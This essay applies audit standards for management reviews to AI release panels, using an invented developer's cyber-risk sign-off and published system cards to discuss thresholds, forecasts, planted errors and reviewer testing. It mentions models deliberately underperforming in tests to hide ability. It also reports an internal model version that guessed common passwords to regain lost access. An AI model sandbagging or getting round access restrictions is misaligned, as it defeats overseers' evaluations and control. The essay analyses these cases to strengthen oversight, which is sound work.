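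The 2009 guidance has an example of a high-level review that passes. The CFO of an alternative fuel manufacturer reviews weekly payroll summaries. He has worked there for ten years and knows the company's seasons, budget and workflows. All the plants run two shifts, six days a week, with about the same number of employees, so an unusual week is easy to spot. The auditor finds that his threshold for flagging differences is low enough and confirms that he properly investigated a sample of those he flagged. She concludes that his review is precise enough for the payroll risks it covers, provided that the controls over the computer reports he uses also work.

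The video game CFO reviewed detailed documents every month, but her review was not precise enough. The payroll CFO's review was precise enough even though he read summaries. They differed in what they were trying to find, and the payroll CFO knew a lot about what the figures should be. Because his review depends on that knowledge, a successor could read the same summaries, use the same threshold, and miss errors that he would have noticed.

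Frequency matters because a review has to happen before an error does serious damage. A yearly comparison of the branches' wages could be thorough and still come after the company had published wrong results for three quarters.

### An invented release panel

Imagine an AI developer that makes six releases a year. A five-person panel approves each one: the chief scientist, who chairs it, and the heads of safety, security, legal and product. Before each decision, the evaluation team sends the panel a 60-page evidence pack. The team also keeps a log of the 40 evaluation runs on the model, including any that crashed or were repeated.

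The developer needs a limit for each risk, and it takes its limit for cyberattacks from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the framework for a hypothetical developer and does not present it as a recommendation. In the framework, a model reaches the first cyber tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The hypothetical developer must then add safeguards before release, such as identity checks on users who want the advanced cyber features. It tests for this tier with 20 such challenges, five for each of four kinds of attack, and treats ten solved as the limit.

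The developer could describe its release control in one sentence:

> The panel reviews safety results before each release.

An auditor could test whether the panel met, but little else. The sentence would be true whether the panel spent two days questioning the evaluation team or ten minutes on the summary page. No one can show that the control failed, because the developer never wrote down what the panel had to do.

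The developer could instead write:

> Seven days before each release, the evaluation team sends the panel the evidence pack and the full log of runs. The panel looks for any reason the model needs stronger safeguards than the ones planned. For each risk, one member who did not help with the tests compares every result with the limit, the previous model's result, and a forecast the team recorded before testing. For cyber risk, she must investigate if the model solves six or more of the 20 challenges, or three or more of the five for any one kind of attack. She must also investigate any result worse than the previous model's and any run in the log that the pack leaves out. She records the cause of each, the evidence for it, and what the team changed or tested again. The panel does not vote until she has resolved them all. Any member can stop the release, and only the board can overrule that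 member. If the team changes the model or its safeguards after testing, the process starts again.

An auditor can go through this description sentence by sentence and look for a release where something else happened. She still has to test whether the panel follows it, because a good description, like a signature, doesn't show that it does. The description also relies on the cyber limit being a number. Many safety judgements have no numerical limit, which makes their precision harder to define.

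A detailed rule can encourage people to do only what it requires. The panel may stop thinking about anything outside the list, and the evaluation team may learn that five solved challenges cause less trouble than six. A vague rule carries the same risk, since a panel with no list can also avoid thinking, and nobody would be able to tell. The detailed rule also begins with an open-ended task, to find any reason for stronger safeguards, so the list is the least that the panel has to do.

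### The six factors in the sign-off

The table gives a weak and a strong form of each factor for the invented panel.

| Factor | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The panel confirms that the team ran the planned tests | The panel looks for reasons to add safeguards or delay the release |
| Level of aggregation | The pack gives one rating for cyber risk | The pack gives a result for each kind of attack and lists the runs behind it |
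| Consistency | Large releases get a meeting and updates get an email | All six releases go through the same steps |
| Correlation to the assertion | The panel relies on a biology quiz to judge whether the model could help a novice make a weapon | The panel relies on a trial of novices doing relevant laboratory tasks with and without the model |
| Predictability of expectations | The team explains the results after seeing them | The team records a forecast, with a range, before testing |
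| Criteria for investigation | Members raise whatever worries them | Members must investigate any result above a number that they set before testing |

With the weak objective, the panel is in the same position as the video game CFO. It can usefully check whether the evaluation team did its job, but it is unlikely to find out that a model is dangerous.

A combined score can mislead even a careful panel. Suppose the model solves five of the 20 cyber challenges, which is half the limit and below the number that triggers an investigation. Four of those five solved challenges may involve attacks on industrial control systems, the equipment that runs power stations and water plants. If the set has only five challenges of that kind, the model has solved four of them and only one of the other 15, but a panel that sees only the 25% total can't know this.

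The criteria for investigation have to allow for chance. Suppose a model is at the limit and would solve half of all such challenges in the long run. In a test of 20, it would solve nine or fewer about 41% of the time. A panel that investigates only when a model solves ten or more would miss this model about two times in five. If the panel investigated at six or more, it would miss the model only about 2% of the time. These figures assume that the challenges are equally hard and independent, and that the testers got the model to do its best.

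As with the branches, the lower threshold causes false alarms. A model that would solve only a quarter of such challenges in the long run would solve six or more about 38% of the time. But six releases a year would produce only a few needless cyber investigations, each perhaps a few days' work. That is less of a burden for the panel than false alarms are for a controller with 40 accounts to check every month.

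Correlation is harder to get right. METR notes that benchmark scores don't map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. A model that fails basic biology questions probably can't guide a novice through making a pathogen, but one that passes them may or may not be able to. In METR's example, if a model scores about as well on these proxy tests as models that other developers have already chosen to treat as possibly dangerous, the developer cautiously presumes that it has reached the same tier unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise.

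The panel also has to be clear about which claim a test supports. If the model refuses every harmful request in tests with its safeguards on, that is evidence about the safeguards, but little evidence of what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the model. The panel needs results with and without the safeguards, because a high refusal rate could hide a large increase in ability.

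The panel can be consistent without using the same tests each time. A test that was hard for last year's model may be trivial for this year's, and a test that every model passes doesn't help the panel distinguish between them. The panel can keep its steps the same and decide in advance what counts as a release. In METR's example, the developer runs lighter tests at several points, such as each time effective computing power doubles, after each phase of later training, and before it gives the model new tools. If the invented developer had no such rule, the product team could call a large change an update and avoid the panel.

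Those test points also matter for how often the review happens. In METR's example, some safeguards have to be in place before the developer uses a model internally, because a model with access to the company's systems could sabotage its safety research or weaken its security. A panel that meets only before public release could be too late to address this risk, even if it reviews the model well.

Competence and authority are the remaining weak points in the invented panel. The heads of legal affairs and product may not be able to judge a virology test, and possibly nobody on the panel can. One signature from a qualified reviewer is worth more than five from people who can't judge the result. The product head's pay may also depend on the release date. The written rule gives every member the authority, on paper, to stop a release, but it doesn't give anyone the knowledge to decide when to do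 so.

### No past period for a new model

Most of the analogy holds. Objective, aggregation, consistency and criteria for investigation apply to a release with little change, because they concern how people carry out a review and don't depend much on its subject. Correlation also applies, but it is harder to show that a benchmark bears on the risk of an attack than that a payroll report bears on the wage bill.

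The analogy is weakest on the predictability of expectations. A branch controller has last year's accounts and a forecast for the same business. A release panel has results for earlier models, but the developer built the new one to be better, and nobody can predict with much confidence how much its scores will rise.

The previous model is sometimes a good substitute for a past period. METR's example has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with an established record. To qualify for a given risk, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests and must not introduce materially different ways for harm to happen. If the developer also knows of no other change that would materially increase the risk, it can use a lighter assessment. This could work well for a smaller, cheaper version of a model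 that people already use. A developer's most capable new model usually won't qualify because it scores higher, even though it is the release that most needs a careful review.

The evaluation team could also extend the trend from earlier models. Suppose the last three solved one, two and four of the 20 cyber challenges. The next will solve eight if the number doubles again, or six if it rises by two, as it did last time. Three results are too few to tell which is right, and seven or nine would also be plausible. In METR's example, the developer publishes the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its estimate of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached, which at least shows the uncertainty. But when the range is wide, almost any result looks normal, as with the unpredictable accounts.

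Even an uncertain forecast can help reviewers notice a score that is unexpectedly low. If the new model solves only two challenges after its predecessor solved four, the testing software may have cut runs short, the team may have used poor instructions, or the model may have refused to try. Comparing the score with the limit of ten would not reveal any of these problems, because two is well below it. The invented panel's rule therefore makes a falling score a reason to investigate, even though a low score looks like good news.

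This check doesn't work if a model deliberately underperforms in tests to hide what it can do, a scenario included in METR's example. Auditors have a similar problem with fraud. Under AS 2305, comparisons alone are not well suited to detecting it, because managers can override controls and adjust entries until the relationships between figures look normal. If the previous model also hid its ability, the scores would rise smoothly and the panel would have no reason to suspect anything.

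The forecast can also be circular. If the evaluation team makes it after seeing early results, it will match the final results, and the panel will take the agreement as reassurance. Recording the forecast before testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the team has usually worked with the model during training and may already know roughly how good it is.

Another difference is that a released model can become more capable after the review, as people find better ways to use it or connect it to new tools, whereas the wages a branch paid in March stay the same. In METR's example, safety margins must allow for improvements after testing and for the possibility that testers did not draw out the model's full capabilities. The developer must also repeat the full assessment of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions.

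With such weak expectations, the invented panel has to rely more on limits fixed in advance and on other controls. METR's example includes testing by independent outsiders and monitoring after release. The developer could also do what the CAQ suggests for accounting estimates and compare its earlier judgements with what happened. Before each release, the panel could write down what it expects users to manage with the model and how often it expects the safeguards to fail, then check six months later. With only six releases a year, it would take several years to learn much about the panel's judgement, and the models would have changed a great deal by then.

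## How can precision be defined when a safety judgement has no numeric threshold?

The invented release panel could set a precise limit for cyber risk because METR's example counts solved challenges. Many real safety judgements have nothing to count. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card with each release, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, contains three such judgements:

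- Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons.
- It concludes that the model does not have "CB-2" capabilities, which concern new ones.
- It does not see a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work that it can attribute to AI.

Only the last has a number in it, and Anthropic publishes only part of the measurements behind that number.

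Other developers are no more exact. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition. The researchers come from SaferAI, which helped devise the benchmark they used, and they scored what companies wrote rather than what they did, though an auditor also has to start from the written rule.

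### What an auditor could test in Anthropic's conclusions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model released in July, defines a model as having CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold. It assumed that Opus 5 did, because the model was more capable than earlier ones it had already treated as passing, and it applied the matching safeguards.

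This judgement doesn't need much precision. If Anthropic is wrong, the main harm is that the safeguards block some legitimate researchers' requests. An auditor can check that the safeguards are running without deciding whether the model crossed the threshold.

The CB-2 judgement needs more precision, because an error could leave a dangerous model with too few safeguards. In the July card, a model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic had numerical results but gave no score that would put a model over CB-2. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a test of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.22. On a task of modelling and designing RNA sequences, its average beat the 75th percentile of 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in that field. Anthropic had set these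 human scores only as marks of "notable capability".

Anthropic relied instead on weaknesses in longer, more open-ended work. In a small series of experiments, it gave models 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model, delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and nothing in another. These three runs are some evidence that Opus 5 is less useful than Mythos 5, but very weak evidence of how far either model is from CB-2, because Mythos 5 finished the task and Anthropic had already judged it to be below that threshold.

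Anthropic used a similar comparison for Opus 5.5 and found that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, gave that model's CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". The judgement on Opus 5.5 inherits that uncertainty, and each further comparison can add a little more.

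Under the July card, a model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic's most significant evidence on replacement was its staff's daily experience of using Opus 5. On acceleration, it looked at the trend in an index of benchmark scores and at internal measures that it publishes only in part, for competitive reasons. It no longer relies on its automated research tasks, because Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of them.

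Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, relied mainly on a staff survey. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it, but their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

| Conclusion | What an auditor could test | What an auditor could not test |
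|---|---|---|
| CB-1 reached | Whether the model outscores earlier ones that Anthropic put in this group, and whether the safeguards are running | How much a novice would gain, without a trial on novices |
| CB-2 not reached | Whether the scores match the logs, and whether the version tested behaves like the one released | Whether the weaknesses would stop a well-resourced team |
| No sustained doubling | Whether Anthropic calculates its measures the same way each time, if it grants access | How fast the research would have gone without AI |

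Outside testing may not fill the gaps in the last column. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 before its release. It assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during development. Anthropic wrote that external testing was consistent with its conclusion, but METR stated that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR worked unpaid and approved the final text after Anthropic had a chance to edit it. An auditor could use METR's findings as evidence about the model, but not as reperformance of Anthropic's judgement.

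METR has sometimes had access to more evidence. Anthropic gave it a nonpublic document containing an internal review and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for acceleration. METR used this document for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. So an outsider can test part of this judgement if the developer allows it.

A number alone would not make the judgement precise. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical review of a later Anthropic card, reports that METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times. Unless the measurement is accurate to within about 5%, a true figure of 2 could easily produce that estimate. Mowshowitz calls such marginal assessments "a function of vibes" and asks what number would lead Anthropic to declare CB-2 reached.

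### Split the judgement into claims that evidence could refute

A conclusion such as "the model does not reach CB-2" is hard to test because it combines several claims. A developer could separate them and state what would count against each. For CB-2, using harmless stand-in tasks, it might write:

| Claim | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model cannot keep a long design project on track by itself | It finishes most of a set of projects that the panel chose before testing |
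| A skilled team gains little from the model | In a trial, teams with the model do clearly better than similar teams without it |
| The team would still need a rare specialist | Specialists who examine the teams' work, without knowing which teams had the model, find little they would have added |

An auditor can then ask which claims the developer tested and how well. The protein experiment is relevant to the claim about long projects. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants on Opus 5 because it judged that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos 5. An auditor would therefore have to look for evidence on the other claims in Anthropic's work on earlier models.

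The same approach works for the research conclusion. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, records a productivity gain of about four times, which Anthropic did not treat as an equal gain in the pace of progress. A simple model shows why the two can differ. Suppose AI makes some tasks four times as fast and leaves the rest alone, and let *s* be the share of the original work time that those tasks took up. The overall speed-up is then

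1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/4).

If *s* is 60%, work goes about 1.8 times as fast, and if it is 70%, about 2.1 times as fast. Speed doubles when *s* is exactly two thirds. Real research is messier, because people choose different projects when some kinds of work become easier, and experiments have to wait for computing power. But an auditor could examine how the developer estimated *s* and see that a small error in it would reverse the conclusion.

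Anthropic already splits some arguments this way. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, the case about misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims, some with numbered parts. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and tests of covert ability can provide evidence against it. Another, that "threat modeling is sufficient", is much harder to refute before something goes wrong, because the relevant evidence would be a threat that nobody had thought of.

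Splitting an argument into claims can also create false confidence. If an argument needs eight independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the argument is about 66% likely to hold. In Anthropic's argument, some claims cover the case where others fail, such as the claim that safeguards would probably mitigate harm from known misalignment, so not every claim has to be true. An auditor would need to know which claims back each other up and which must all be true. As with the branch accounts, a shared cause can also make several claims wrong at once, for example if the model deliberately underperforms in all the tests.

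### Write down in advance what would change the decision

A panel can set its criteria for investigation without a numerical scale by describing an event that would meet them. For CB-2, it might agree before testing to treat the threshold as reached if the model completes three of five design projects, or if two of three outside specialists would rather work from the model's plan than from a capable colleague's. This would answer Mowshowitz's question, at least for one developer and one year. It would also let an auditor check from the results whether the panel followed its rule.

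The July card has something close to such a test. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 5 were a bigger practical jump than its scores suggested, staff would have adopted it more than they did. This is a good argument because heavy adoption would have counted against the conclusion. It would be stronger if Anthropic had published the level of adoption it expected before anyone saw the figures. Without that, a reader can't tell whether a somewhat higher figure would have changed the decision or only led to a different explanation.

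The panel also has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes how Anthropic handled this for Claude Opus 4. The company had not determined that the model crossed its threshold for help with weapons, but could not rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger protections. Requiring stronger protections whenever a panel can't rule out that a threshold has been crossed makes a vague threshold safer, but no clearer. An auditor can check whether the panel followed this rule or treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

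The main objection to setting criteria in advance is that a panel may choose them badly. Anthropic's automated research tasks were a reasonable way to rule out dangerous ability until models began to pass nearly all of them. If the company had promised to treat a model that passed them as over the threshold, it would have had to keep that promise even if it believed, perhaps rightly, that the model could not replace its researchers. Its August risk report lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. A developer should be free to update a rule that no longer works.

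A developer may change a rule for a good reason or because the model is about to fail it, and the new text can look the same in both cases. So an auditor would want the date of each change, the reason for it, the person who approved it, and the results that person had already seen. She would also apply the old rule to the new model. If the old rule would have stopped the release and the new one allows it, the developer should justify the change separately from the release.

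### Have independent panels judge the same evidence

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a "noise audit", which measures unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. At an insurance company, executives wrote realistic cases, and dozens of underwriters independently set premiums for them. The executives expected two underwriters' premiums for the same case to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, as when one sets a premium of $9,500 and the other $16,700.

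The audit did not require knowing the right premium, which makes it attractive for AI safety, where there is no record of correct answers to check against. A developer could give the same evidence pack to two or three panels that do not talk to each other. Each member would privately record the probability that the model meets the definition of CB-2 before their panel discussed the pack and voted.

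The private probabilities matter because a vote can hide most of the disagreement. Suppose five members put the chance that the model is above the threshold at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. They would vote four to one that it is below, and the minutes would look fairly reassuring. Verbal estimates can hide disagreement too. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, wrote in 1964 that colleagues who had all agreed to the phrase "serious possibility" turned out to mean anything from 20% to 80%. The claims in Anthropic's risk report include phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which could conceal a similar range unless the developer attaches numbers to them.

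If panels give yes-or-no answers, an auditor should not rely on the percentage of cases where they agree. Suppose two panels look at 20 old packs, each rejects one, and they reject different ones. They agree on 18 of 20, or 90%. But two panels that each rejected 5% of packs at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

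κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The chance-corrected agreement here is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0, so these panels show no sign of detecting the same thing. Releases are too rare to calculate this from live decisions, so a developer would have to use old or constructed packs with the outcome removed.

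Agreement between the panels doesn't show that they are right. People who work for the same company, read the same pack and know the same launch date can share a mistake, and both panels may fail to notice that the evaluation team left out a test. The unanimous staff survey for Opus 4.6 has this weakness, since all 16 respondents worked for the developer. Outsiders on one panel would help, though they would still depend on the pack.

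An auditor learns more when panels disagree than when they agree. If one panel would approve a release and another would stop it on the same evidence, at least one is wrong, and the developer can't claim that its review reliably catches models over the threshold. Some disagreement within a panel is useful, because a virologist and a security engineer should notice different things. It becomes a problem when the decision depends on who was on the panel.

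### Score experts on questions with known answers

Panels can agree and still be badly calibrated. For instance, a third of the claims they call 95% certain might turn out to be false. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, described a way to measure calibration in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). In his "classical model", experts answer questions from their own field whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that she expects the truth to fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time.

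The analyst then compares these expected shares with what happened. Suppose two experts answer ten questions each:

| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a perfect expert | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To get it, the analyst calculates 2*n* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *n* is the number of questions, *s* the observed share in each column and *p* the expected share, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Expert B's ranges are far too narrow, since six of the ten answers fell outside them. Cooke also scores how informative an expert is, because anyone can be well calibrated by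 giving very wide ranges. He multiplies the two scores to weight each expert's opinion on the questions that matter, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off.

Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) tested whether weighting experts by performance works better than weighting them equally. They took 33 studies that had used Cooke's method, calculated weights from some of the questions with known answers and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that combined calibration and informativeness. The gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration on the remaining questions was somewhat worse than with equal weights. Cooke was testing his own method, and the remaining questions were of the same kind as those used to set the weights.

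A release panel could fairly quickly build a set of forecasts with known answers. Before each round of testing, members could forecast how many cyber challenges the model will solve, how many of 100 attempts to get past the safeguards will succeed, and what an outside tester will find. They could learn most of the answers within weeks. With ten questions per release and six releases a year, each member would make 60 scored forecasts annually.

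These scores may not carry over to the safety judgement itself. Someone who predicts benchmark results well may know little about why weapons programmes fail, and nobody can score forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened. The analyst can choose questions as similar as possible to the real one, but for an unprecedented risk even the most similar question may be very different. The scores are more useful for identifying whom to distrust. If an expert is wildly overconfident about next month's test results, the developer has a reason to discount her certainty about things that nobody can check.

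### Plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find

A developer can measure a review's precision more directly by putting known errors into the evidence pack. These could include a score that differs from the log, a crashed run counted in the summary as the model's failure, or a chart that labels safeguards-on results as safeguards-off.

Suppose reviewers miss a share *m* of such errors. Their chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

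*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a panel catches all ten errors, the upper bound on its miss rate is 26%, because a panel that misses about a quarter of errors would still sometimes catch all ten by luck.

| Errors planted, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If the panel misses one of ten planted errors, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to 39%. This hypothetical panel could review 30 planted errors in a year, five before each of its six releases. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and equally hard to find, which real ones are not, so an auditor should also look at which kinds the panel missed.

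Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed in the 1970s using planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find eight of ten planted errors, they have probably found about 80% of the real ones. If they found 12 real errors, there were probably about 15, so about three remain.

That inference fails if planted errors are easier to find than real ones. The person planting them can use only mistakes she can imagine, and reviewers may learn her habits. They may also read more carefully if they know someone is counting the errors they find. A developer can make planted errors more realistic by copying real ones that have already got through. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists two. Anthropic had charted scores from the public version of a reasoning test instead of the semi-private version, and had wrongly described which of the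 test's data it trained on. Neither mistake concerned a safety threshold, but a pack on weapons risk could easily contain similar ones.

A panel could also catch every wrong number and still misjudge what the correct numbers mean. To test this, the developer could change the results in an old pack so that the model meets the written criteria for CB-2, if they exist, and see whether the panel refuses the release. If errors were planted in a live review, someone outside the panel would have to list them and hand over a corrected pack before the vote. A practice run on an old pack keeps planted errors from influencing a real release, but the reviewers will know that their decision won't affect one.

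### Qualitative materiality and the case against forced numbers

Accountants also have to judge errors whose importance doesn't depend only on size. Many companies used to treat a misstatement of less than 5% as unimportant. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the SEC's staff accepted 5% as a first step but rejected relying on it alone. They said a smaller error could be material if, for example, it turned a loss into a profit, hid a failure to meet analysts' expectations, raised managers' pay or concealed an unlawful transaction. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $100 million, and it earns $99.5 million but reports $100.2 million. The error is 0.7%, but it hides the shortfall and may well change what investors do.

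A release panel could keep a similar list of findings that need investigation whatever the score, such as a model showing a dangerous ability that no earlier model had, concealing what it is doing, or getting around a safeguard that other conclusions depend on. In a possible case from the July card, a version of Opus 5 in internal use accidentally lost access to a service and tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that they did not reflect significant risk because the model was trying to finish the user's task. That judgement is debatable, but Anthropic was right to look at the kind of behaviour as well as the rate.

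Ordered categories can be useful without percentages. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An auditor could test that change by asking what evidence prompted it and whether similar evidence about another model had the same effect. AS 2201 lets auditors decide whether a weak control creates a "reasonable possibility" of a misstatement without estimating a percentage.

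Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher, argued in *Keep It Complex* (2010) that asking experts for a single definitive answer can hide what they don't know and where their assumptions differ. He recommended that advisers present several interpretations and the conditions under which each holds. His argument applies to the five private probabilities above. Their average, about 21%, would be a poor summary because no member gave that figure and it hides the member who said 60%. She may have misread a table or noticed something the others missed. The panel should keep the full range, find out why she said 60%, and record what evidence would change her mind.

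## How can an auditor show that an expert review was actually performed?

A panel can have precise criteria and well-calibrated members and still approve a release without doing the review. An auditor tests the control's operating effectiveness to find out whether the panel did the work. In a 2013 alert, the PCAOB staff describe the evidence she needs for a management review. She selects some of the occasions when the reviewer should have performed it. For each one, she looks for evidence of the steps he took to identify and investigate significant differences, the conclusions he reached, and any corrections that followed. She also considers any errors she finds elsewhere in the audit that the review should have caught.

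Riskier controls need more testing, and under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13* the evidence should also be more persuasive the higher the auditor assesses the risk. The staff rated even the branch expense review as higher risk, because this one control covers several claims about several large accounts. A release panel should rank higher still, because it relies mostly on judgement and decides in a single vote whether a model is safe enough in several respects. With six releases a year, the auditor has few reviews to test, so she needs stronger evidence from each one.

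### Testing one release

Suppose the invented developer plans to release a model in June. The head of security, who took no part in the tests, reviews the cyber results for the panel. The model solved seven of the 20 challenges, up from four for the previous model. It solved four of the five attacks on industrial control systems, but one attack on a website, compared with two for the previous model. The evidence pack covers 38 of the 40 runs in the evaluation team's log. Under the panel's written rule, the head of security must investigate five things: the total, the industrial control score, the lower website score and each of the two missing runs.

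The auditor can ask the reviewer to explain his review. She learns more by asking what score he expected, which result he looked into first, and what would have made him vote against the release than by asking whether he read the pack, because anyone can say yes to that. He says that the industrial control attacks worried him most and explains why. This suggests that he understands the task, but he may have prepared the answer that morning, and an honest reviewer can forget what he did in a busy week. So she separately asks the evaluation team what questions he asked them. Fogarty and colleagues recommend that experienced auditors conduct these interviews because the reviews are subjective and complex.

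The evaluation team may not tell the auditor everything. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change, or stand to gain from a release. They suggest private interviews, anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection.

The head of security's annotated copy of the pack is better evidence than his own account of the review. A note is more convincing than initials if only someone who had studied the page could have written it, such as "same trick in all four?" beside the industrial control results. The auditor should get the notes from the developer's document system, which records when he made them, because he could annotate a fresh copy the day before she arrives. She could also misread a page without notes, since some careful reviewers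 write little down. In June she finds notes on four matters, all dated before the vote, and the review looks thorough.

She then picks one of his questions and traces how it was resolved. She chooses it herself because he would naturally offer his best one. On the second day, he had asked the evaluation team whether the four successful industrial control attacks had anything in common. The team replied that all four challenges contained the same flaw, so the model had needed only one trick. He asked for a better test, so the team gave each challenge a different flaw and reran all five. This time the model solved two. The auditor finds the new runs in the log, with dates that match the messages.

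The rerun is much stronger evidence than a note in the margin, because the reviewer would have needed several colleagues and a computer log to fake it. It also shows that his review had an effect. But the new result cuts the total from seven to five, just below the number that requires an investigation. If a team reruns tests only when it dislikes the results, it will eventually get the results it wants. The auditor therefore checks that the panel saw both results, and that the team also reruns tests when a reassuring score looks doubtful.

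The auditor can also attend the panel's meeting. The PCAOB generally ranks observing a control below inspecting documents, but Fogarty and colleagues argue that for reviews that depend on judgement, attending the meeting may give far better evidence than calendar invitations, slides and the participants' educational qualifications. They are probably right about a release panel, which does much of its review by talking. In the June meeting, the auditor can see whether the other members have read the pack, whether anyone challenges the explanation about the shared flaw, and whether the head of product's impatience cuts the discussion short. What she sees can still mislead her, because the members know she is there and may behave differently.

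None of these procedures can reliably reveal a question that the head of security should have asked but didn't. To find one, the auditor has to redo the review herself. She takes the pack, the log, the previous model's results and the forecast, applies the panel's rule, and lists everything that needs investigating before she sees his notes. The PCAOB staff include this step in their branch example but don't say when to do it. The auditor should do this test, which is the strongest, before the interviews and the inspection, because someone who has just read a convincing list of four problems is less likely to notice a fifth.

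Her list has five items and his has four. He never looked into the lower website score, perhaps because it seemed like good news. When the auditor asks about it, the evaluation team finds that a new time limit had cut short two of the website attacks. The model may be better at attacking websites than its score suggests, and the panel was about to vote without knowing this.

Reperformance works best on the part of a review that follows rules. Panel members must also look for any reason the model needs stronger safeguards, and two good experts could find different reasons without either having failed. A perfect match between the auditor's list and the reviewer's can also be misleading, because the evaluation team may have told the reviewer what to write. The auditor can check this by tracing how the reviewer arrived at his list. If the review pack itself is wrong, she and the head of security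 may agree on the wrong answer, so she has to test the information separately.

### The reviewer's competence and authority

The auditor also tests whether the reviewer has the competence and authority to do the job. The PCAOB staff suggest that she use her knowledge of the people involved and her experience with them in current and earlier audits. Someone auditing the invented panel for the first time has no such experience and must rely on what she sees. The head of security's question about a shared trick is better evidence of his competence than his job title, but his failure to investigate the website score is evidence against it.

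His authority is harder to test. On paper, any member can stop a release, so the auditor looks for a time when somebody tried to and finds out what happened. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests similar tests for AI developers. An auditor would look for recorded cases in which the safety framework stopped or materially changed a decision, and check whether any deployment went ahead despite documented, unresolved concerns. Finding neither in six releases proves little, because there may have been no reason to stop any of them.

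### What six releases can show

With only six releases a year, the auditor can test every approval the release panel gives. Auditors of company accounts can test less. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, they need enough evidence that important quarterly controls work at the end of the year, but they don't need sufficient evidence for each quarter separately. This makes sense because their opinion is about one date. It would be a poor rule for a release panel, because an untested approval could leave a dangerous model in use.

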